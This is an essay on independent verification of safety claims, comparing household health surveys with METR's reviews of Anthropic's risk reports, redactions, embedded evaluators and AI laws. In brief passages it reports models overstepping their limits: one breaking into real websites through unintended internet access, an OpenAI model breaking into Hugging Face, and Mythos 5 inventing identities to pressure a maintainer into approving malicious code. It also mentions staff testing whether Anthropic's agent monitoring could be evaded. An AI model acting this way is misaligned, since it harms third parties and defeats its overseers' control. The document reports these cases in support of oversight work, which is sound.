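National statisticians have less freedom. An institute under India's health ministry produces the country's version of the DHS. In October 2019 the prime minister declared rural India free of open defecation, but the institute's 2019–21 survey found that 19 per cent of households still had no toilet to use. The ministry suspended the institute's director in July 2023, citing recruitment irregularities, but Indian journalists linked the suspension to findings the government disliked. Whatever the reason, other statisticians will have noticed the suspension. Tanzania went further in 2018 by making it a crime to publish statistics that contradicted the official ones. Its parliament removed the offence a year later, after the World Bank objected.

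Citizens can also collect their own data. In 2005 the Indian education charity Pratham began sending volunteers to villages to test children at home, including those who weren't at school that day. The volunteer shows the child letters, words, a short paragraph and a story at the level of the second year of school, and records the hardest one the child can read. In 2018 only about half of rural children in their fifth year of school could read the story. The survey, known as ASER, covers hundreds of thousands of children, and groups in East Africa, Pakistan and elsewhere have copied it.

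The Indian government runs its own tests in schools. In 2021, the researchers Doug Johnson and Andres Parrado compared the sources and found that the official averages were much higher than ASER's and that the official ranking of states was almost unrelated to ASER's. ASER is a crude test, and its results fluctuate from year to year. But parents can understand it, and no school or ministry gains from a high score.

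### The loss of American funding

The DHS programme depended heavily on one donor, the United States. In January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid, and the following month it cancelled the programme's contract. Work stopped on surveys already under way, and researchers who had not yet registered could not get data from the archive. Later that year, interim money from the Gates Foundation let ICF resume some surveys and reopen the archive, but it did not replace the long-term commitment that countries had relied on to plan their next surveys. UNICEF's surveys continued, though UNICEF also depends on donors who were cutting aid.

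The damage will take years to appear in the figures. The UN group extends each country's trend to the present, so a country that last held a survey in 2021 will still have an estimate of child mortality for 2026. The estimate will have a wider uncertainty range, but a reader who looks only at the headline figure won't realise that the country hasn't surveyed mothers for five years.

Child mortality figures are fairly trustworthy because the data come from mothers rather than from the clinics being assessed. Statisticians also use the same method everywhere, so odd results stand out. Funders kept paying for surveys for forty years, whatever the previous ones had found. When results embarrassed a government, someone outside it could usually publish them. A check on an AI company likewise needs a separate source of data, a common method, steady funding and outsiders with the right to publish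 the results.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in letting outsiders examine its claims about risk. METR, the non-profit that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, has done most of these reviews. It began with a pilot report, in which Anthropic argued in mid-2025 that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

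The next important review was less favourable. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, in AI or any other field. Its evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used Claude. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

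They objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. They also found that one person had left a question blank and Anthropic had counted the blank as a "no", an error that matters more in a small survey than in one of 7,000 mothers. METR had reason to distrust such surveys, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. A more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it replaced the researchers.

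METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone. Without the review, readers would have had no reason to examine the weak argument for a correct conclusion, and the next time Anthropic argued in the same way, the conclusion might have been wrong.

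### Just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. By then, its threshold for automated AI research depended mainly on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident account in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

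The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so it can't settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and called it only plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR objected to the public wording. Anthropic had said nothing false, but a company near a threshold has a reason to understate how close it is, and "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a comfortable distance to anyone who can't see the number.

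### How to measure the pace of research

METR's review accompanied a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against its date, measured how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025, and divided the second slope by the first.

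Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, and Brinsa adds the staff's own estimates.

| What METR measured or judged | How many times the old pace |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |
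| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Staff's impression of how much faster they work | about 12 |

This comparison has the same weakness as McArthur and Rasmussen's for child mortality. A slow period before the dividing date makes later progress look fast, and Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025. The 95 per cent interval doesn't account for this, because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models and dates.

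The figure for all developers is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it is. Or other companies may train their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor comparison.

METR knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, whereas outsiders can date a model only by its release. It also had scores for models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also made a lasting change of pace more likely than a single leap followed by ordinary progress. Friedman's series on the development goals ended in 2010, and a few more points at the end of a short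 series can change the result a good deal.

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, a figure based on its judgement, not a calculation. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

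### Twelve times faster at a desk

The two kinds of figure in the table can both be right, although the last row looks implausible beside the others. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the developer's methods use it, and that researchers improve only the methods.

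In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year instead of ninefold. If computing power still only triples, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which takes three normal years' worth of discoveries. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that research output grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries three times as fast takes about nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas would run out sooner.

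That is close to what the staff reported, but neither figure is solid. Cotra's depends on a very simple model of research. The staff gave their estimates through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Other measures of productivity are no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded that AI was very unlikely to be making the staff four times as fast at everything they did.

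Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. From the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her colleagues who leaned toward the opposite conclusion were judging the situation in July, while she was judging it in October, so they may not disagree much.

Those three months matter because benchmark scores lag behind changes in the pace of research. If researchers begin to find improvements twice as fast in January, the first model that benefits may finish training in the spring. Evaluators then have to test that model and several more before they can distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good result. By then, the faster research has been going on for most of a year. Zinner reports that early in November Anthropic added to its stock-market filing that it had in the past failed to identify such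 an acceleration until after it had happened.

Outside review takes longer still. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after the date its review covered. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Relying on forecasts solves the problem of lag, since a company can act before a change shows up in the data. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and forecasts were among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

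### What METR could see, and who paid

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse any request, but gave the team more than it had expected. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

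This was far more access than most outsiders have had, but it only partly meets the first of the four conditions, because METR independently analysed data that Anthropic had produced. A survey team that audited a clinic by carefully reading its registers would catch bad arithmetic and odd patterns, but would miss an entry for a child who never came. METR does collect its own data on released models. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need for them, without relying on any company's records.

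AI companies have hardly any common method of assessment yet. The closest equivalent to a MICS is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The study of research speed covered only Anthropic, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's pace is unusual.

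METR does better on funding. According to Bot Mutiny, it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could manage financially without a company's goodwill. But it would find it hard to work without a company's cooperation, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future.

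Two episodes show how fragile the arrangement was. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had someone without the conflict review that person's work.

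### What Anthropic redacted

METR had full control over its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR could say where a redaction mattered and describe some of the missing evidence in general terms. It told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

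Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, said they were also commercially sensitive, and admitted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are credible. If rapid progress is dangerous, it would be dangerous to publish a list of the methods that doubled a company's pace, and the list would also be valuable to competitors. Without seeing it, an outsider can't tell which concern led to a particular deletion.

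Household surveys also contain confidential information, but the programmes publish their raw data after removing names and shifting the recorded location of each village by a few kilometres. These rules protect the mothers who answered; the government whose record is being judged is not entitled to protection. For METR's assessment, the company under review decided what was confidential. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any assessment, but wants Congress to demand the full version. A less drastic remedy would be for a second group of evaluators to read the complete evidence and say whether the redactions gave readers a different impression.

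The terms of METR's other reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. A right of veto does harm even when nobody uses it, because readers would never learn about a review that a company had suppressed.

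### The filters that were off

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a failure that no outsider had found. Its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web put the number of these conversations at 133 million. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security specialist's point of view, the failure had lasted eleven months before the company noticed.

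These were the filters that engineers had worked hard to build into every product after the ASL-3 decision. Contractors hired to rate answers probably pose less danger than the general public, but Anthropic had to correct the risk rating in its February report because of the gap. METR's published reviews of the two Risk Reports covered automated research and misalignment, so they were unlikely to reveal the gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but, as thezvi notes, did not. Anthropic did publish Claude's review of the misalignment chapter, but that is hardly an independent check on claims about Claude.

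thezvi also points to a similar oversight in Anthropic's testing. In 141,006 test runs a model had access to the open internet that nobody had intended, and in three incidents it broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it went back through its old records after the trouble at OpenAI.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both failures, since it could probably have kept quiet about the filters. But a system that relies on the company to notice and report its own failures will miss whatever the company overlooks. Checking whether a filter is on is far easier than estimating the pace of research. An auditor could send a harmless test phrase that the filter is supposed to block through every route people use to reach the models. The auditor would need a complete list of those routes, as a survey team needs a complete list of villages, and getting that list would be the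 hard part.

### Government testers

Governments have also set up testing bodies. Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States has a smaller counterpart within its Commerce Department. Both test companies' models, sometimes before release. They don't need money from the companies, and they can employ people with access to classified information about weapons. That access matters for the biological threshold because a private evaluator may not know which advice is dangerous.

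Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. The incident shows that outside testers can provoke behaviour that a company has not reported, and that their tests need safeguards.

Governments set up both institutes to work by agreement with the companies, with no legal power to demand a model, so a developer can refuse testing just as a country can refuse to admit a survey team. Public funding can also end, as the DHS contract did, and a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it. The British institute has tended to publish broad trends without naming the models, which helps readers judge the technology but not check whether a particular company's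 report was accurate.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in development, so a test of the finished product would have come too late. Many dangers also depend on conditions outside the model, such as whether anyone is monitoring it, which an evaluator who sees only the model can't check. Apollo Research, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to do this work itself, but the OpenAI case still supports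 the idea.

Inspections of this kind have already found new weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI. In early 2026, METR's staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and they later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR employees may publish their conclusions without a veto, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. But Anthropic can still require them to remove certain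 sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so they have less freedom than the child mortality group.

Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges there that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying for its own inspection and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but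 it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a damning report could hurt that work.

If every large developer paid into a common fund and someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators, no company could dismiss an evaluator whose findings it disliked by ending a contract. The fund would also have to survive the loss of any single donor, which the DHS programme could not do without a rescue.

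Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that an AI company state its safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. For example, the company might claim that its biological-weapons filters cover every use of a model. Evaluators with an employee's access could look for exceptions, and with luck they would have found the contractors' platforms in the first month instead of the eleventh. Apollo Research warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the evaluators are understaffed or the company ignores their findings when making decisions.

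### What more access can't fix

Very few people can do this work, because it requires understanding how developers train frontier models, and most people who understand that already work for a developer or could earn more at one. METR helped invent the frameworks, reviews the reports written under them, tests the companies' monitoring and now has staff inside Anthropic. Its reviewers have criticised Anthropic often enough to show that they remain independent. But if METR overlooks a problem, nearly every check will miss it too. Two rival groups estimate child mortality, so readers know to be careful when the groups disagree. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would at least let a second team check the results.

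Each additional evaluator is another place from which secrets can leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds details of unreleased models needs security close to the developer's own, though a company could use such incidents as an excuse to keep all evaluators out.

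Giving auditors better access doesn't fix a weak standard. Surveyors accurately counted the households with "improved" water, and an auditor who repeated their work would have confirmed that 91 per cent of the world's population had it, even though the count included contaminated boreholes. An auditor can likewise confirm that an AI company followed its framework to the letter, but if the framework's wording is that the company "may consider" a safeguard, the company complies whether or not it adopts one. A favourable audit could then make things worse, because an outsider's approval would make a weak promise more credible.

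METR avoided this problem in its review of the February report by checking whether the evidence supported the conclusion, rather than whether Anthropic had complied with its policy. An auditor can check the evidence in any company's report this way, however loosely the company has worded its commitments.

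## What follows when a target is missed or a threshold is crossed?

An auditor can establish that a government or company has broken a commitment, but someone else has to decide what happens next. After missing a development goal, governments have usually set a new deadline.

The UN's final report on the MDGs, published in July 2015, showed that the world would miss several of the targets due that year. That September, governments adopted the SDGs, which set new targets on the same subjects for 2030.

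| Target for 2015 | Result | Successor for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut child mortality by two thirds | Down by about half | At most 25 deaths per 1,000 births in every country |
| Cut maternal mortality by three quarters | Down by about 45 per cent | Fewer than 70 deaths per 100,000 births worldwide |
| Halve the proportion of people who are hungry | Down by about 45 per cent | End hunger |
| Halve the proportion without basic sanitation | Down by about 30 per cent | Sanitation for everyone |

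The new targets were more ambitious than the ones the world had just missed. No government had to account for its failure before signing up to them, and none faced a sanction. According to *Beyond 2030* (2024), a paper from two research centres at Cambridge, one weakness of both sets of goals is that countries and companies have no incentive to achieve them, let alone a binding requirement.

The goals leave out penalties for good reasons. A donor that punished high child mortality by cutting health aid would probably cause more children to die. Governments also miss targets because of wars, droughts and debts they did not choose. Few would have signed up to 169 targets if missing one could cost them money.

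Twenty-one of the SDG targets were due by 2020, including an end to overfishing, and the world missed most of them. They are still on the UN's list with their old dates. Governments agreed on new targets for wildlife and habitats, due by 2030, at a conference in Montreal in 2022.

The High-level Political Forum, the UN meeting at which governments present their voluntary reviews, cannot order a government to do anything or make it return the next year with a remedy. Ministers negotiate a joint declaration there each July, and heads of government attend every four years. At the next such summit, in September 2027, they are due to start discussing what comes after 2030. *Beyond 2030* proposes 20-year goals, with assessments every five years that suggest corrective action. These assessments would reveal trouble earlier, but the paper leaves open what should happen to a country that is off track.

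### Do reviews and rankings change policy?

If missing a target harms only a government's reputation, the target's effect depends largely on whether embarrassment changes what the government does. The record of peer review isn't encouraging. Donor countries in the OECD have examined one another's aid programmes since the 1960s. These reviews may have improved how donors spend their aid, but most donors still give far less than the UN asks for.

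Rankings have done better. The American government's annual report on human trafficking sorts countries into tiers, and a 2015 study by the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them. The United States can also withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier, so shame was not the only pressure. The study is better evidence about laws than about trafficking itself, which is much harder to measure.

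The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Many governments set up committees to improve their position, and India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank assessed only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the score for the whole country. In 2021 the Bank abandoned the ranking after investigators found that its staff had improperly altered the figures for China, Saudi Arabia and other countries. The concern about rankings that led governments to change their laws also created a reason to falsify the figures.

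The SDGs have an unofficial ranking too, which a research network led by Jeffrey Sachs publishes every year. It is harder for a minister to act on, because it combines about a hundred statistics and a single reform barely changes a country's place. That also makes it less tempting to manipulate.

### A threshold declared in a share prospectus

Anthropic announced in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and American law required it to describe the risks of its business to investors. Investors can sue if such a filing is misleading or omits something important.

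Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it removed the earlier denial and announced that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

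Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the third version. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that this judgment and the company's later declaration can both be true, because the judgment is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading. Outside the company, METR had already thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, and Cotra had argued four days before the declaration that Anthropic was past it.

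Anthropic made the announcement in the filing before the share sale, which suggests that legal liability prompted a disclosure that its voluntary policy had not. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed a threshold, but those reports come out only every three to six months. An investor who bought shares between reports could have complained that the company had withheld something important. Anthropic might have made the announcement promptly anyway, but it had a strong reason to include it in the filing.

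Anthropic's policy sets out five plans for this threshold: security research, comprehensive records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, an in-house search for jailbreaks, and Risk Reports subject to outside review. The plans do not include stopping, and the company's promises to delay depend on what it knows about its competitors.

Much of this work was already under way or finished. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, five weeks before the declaration. The records are due on 1 January 2027, whether or not the company has met the threshold. The declaration therefore added little to what Anthropic had to do, and this may have made the declaration easier to issue.

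The strongest duty is outside review. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly unredacted version. The reviewer also assesses whether the redactions were reasonable, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. That would fix much of what went wrong with the redactions in METR's November assessment. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. The company has declared the threshold met based on models it hasn't built yet, so on a literal reading the duty may not apply to the next report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could settle this by commissioning the review anyway.

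At this point, the policy recommends much more demanding standards for the whole industry, though Anthropic hasn't promised to meet them. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

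Anthropic added in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of the threshold and would publish more. It also warned investors that as AI does more of its research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes". Nine days later it completed the largest share offering on record, raising $81 billion, so any deterrent effect the declaration had on investors was too small to keep the offering from succeeding.

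### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision.

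Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

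The delay is poor evidence that crossing a threshold leads a company to slow down. Anthropic had declared the threshold met 20 days earlier, but in the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard that the company had recently set for its next generation of models, and doesn't mention the threshold. The declaration and the delay may have had a common cause, since a company that expects its research to speed up has more reason to improve its security.

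OpenAI's pause in the summer had a more obvious cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to stop training. By then a model had already done damage. A precautionary rule is supposed to make a company act earlier, as Anthropic did before it began to train a model.

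Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and the postponed model can use whatever they discover.

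Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. If this continued throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model.

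These figures come from the group's own model of something that has never happened, and the group favours a much longer pause. They also measure only one benefit. Amodei's stated purpose was to have better security in place before training starts, so six weeks could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Evaluators inside the company could check in January whether the security has improved.

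### What the law adds

Three sets of rules now put some legal force behind company frameworks.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks; the code explains how |
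| Who decides the content | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | The company, within a process set by the code |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law applies in full to companies that develop very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers, but each company sets its own thresholds. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework,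 unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

The EU goes furthest in specifying what safety commitments should contain. Its AI Act is binding, and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to examine four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. They also agree to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria set in advance. This is close to a pause commitment, and Anthropic, which signed in 2025, remained a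 signatory after dropping its own pause commitment. But each company writes its own criteria, so it decides how strict the condition is. Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it.

Regulators have had little time to enforce any of this. New York's law isn't yet in force, and the European Commission gained its power to fine only in August. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California as still at the beginning of implementation. The state has to decide, for example, which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The argument over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex is the kind of dispute that California's attorney general could take to court. A case against a company with a vaguely worded framework would be hard to win.

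Gallagher finds that the American laws set weak minimum standards, provide no independent way to verify that a company has followed its framework, and do nothing to stop it from weakening the framework later. She also thinks the fines are too small to matter. Early in 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year, or a million dollars about every 26 minutes. Under the European rules, it could be fined up to three per cent of that yearly revenue, or about $600 million.

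Ziosi and colleagues defend the California approach as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting, so the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies some means of checking them. But their report also concludes that California needs better outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since joined AI companies or the state agency that receives the incident reports, so they have both expertise and a stake in the subject.

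Amodei's November essay goes beyond all three sets of rules by proposing a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with the law.

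This was more favorable to the states than an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, a federal bill, and doubts that it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. In March the White House had recommended overriding state AI laws without replacing them with any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

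### The cost of an honest answer

A heavier penalty for crossing a threshold does not always make a commitment stronger, because a company that may have crossed the threshold compares the cost of admitting it with the cost of getting caught hiding it. Suppose an honest report would lead to a delay costing $100 million. If the fine for hiding the result is $1 million, hiding it is cheaper even when the company is certain to be caught. If the fine is $600 million, hiding it is cheaper on average only when the chance of getting caught is below one in six.

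Now suppose lawmakers double the delay to be stricter. An honest report then costs $200 million, and hiding the result pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The longer delay makes honesty less attractive. Payments for each vaccinated child had the same flaw, since a larger reward for good figures also made false ones more profitable.

Companies don't decide by this calculation alone. Staff have consciences and may talk to journalists, and a cover-up could destroy a company's reputation. Most distortion also consists of small, defensible choices about tests, which a fine for lying wouldn't cover. But the calculation shows why the penalty for crossing a threshold and the penalty for misreporting it need to be considered separately.

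Countries that use the euro promise to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income, and the EU can fine those that don't. No government has ever paid such a fine. In 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines for France and Germany, and in 2016 they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero, because fining a government for lacking money seemed absurd. The limit still gave governments a reason to understate their deficits. In 2009 Greece raised its reported deficit for the previous year from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent.

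In 2011 the EU gained a separate power to fine governments for false statistics. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 for misreporting in the region of Valencia, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for misreporting in Salzburg. The fines were small for national governments, but officials could defend them more easily because a government cannot blame a recession for false figures.

### Four ways to protect candour

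The best evidence supports making the people who measure compliance financially independent of those they measure. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists had auditors randomly assigned to some factories and paid from a central fund, while a second team repeated some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under the new system, and the factories cut their pollution.

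The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. An auditor can also measure smoke far more easily than a model's ability to help build a weapon. Gallagher therefore also wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. In American accounting, an independent board sets the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. She cites a proposal for licensed private regulators that would compete to develop methods, while the government would decide what the regulators had to achieve. The licensing agency would have to keep them from competing by being lenient.

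Lawmakers can also attach the heaviest duties to disclosure. A company would then face minor consequences for announcing that it had crossed a threshold and serious ones for concealing it. California's ban on false statements works this way, though with a small fine, and so do the rules for share offerings. But a company can disclose a serious risk truthfully and carry on. Anthropic has disclosed that it expects AI progress to double in speed, and securities law requires it only to tell investors.

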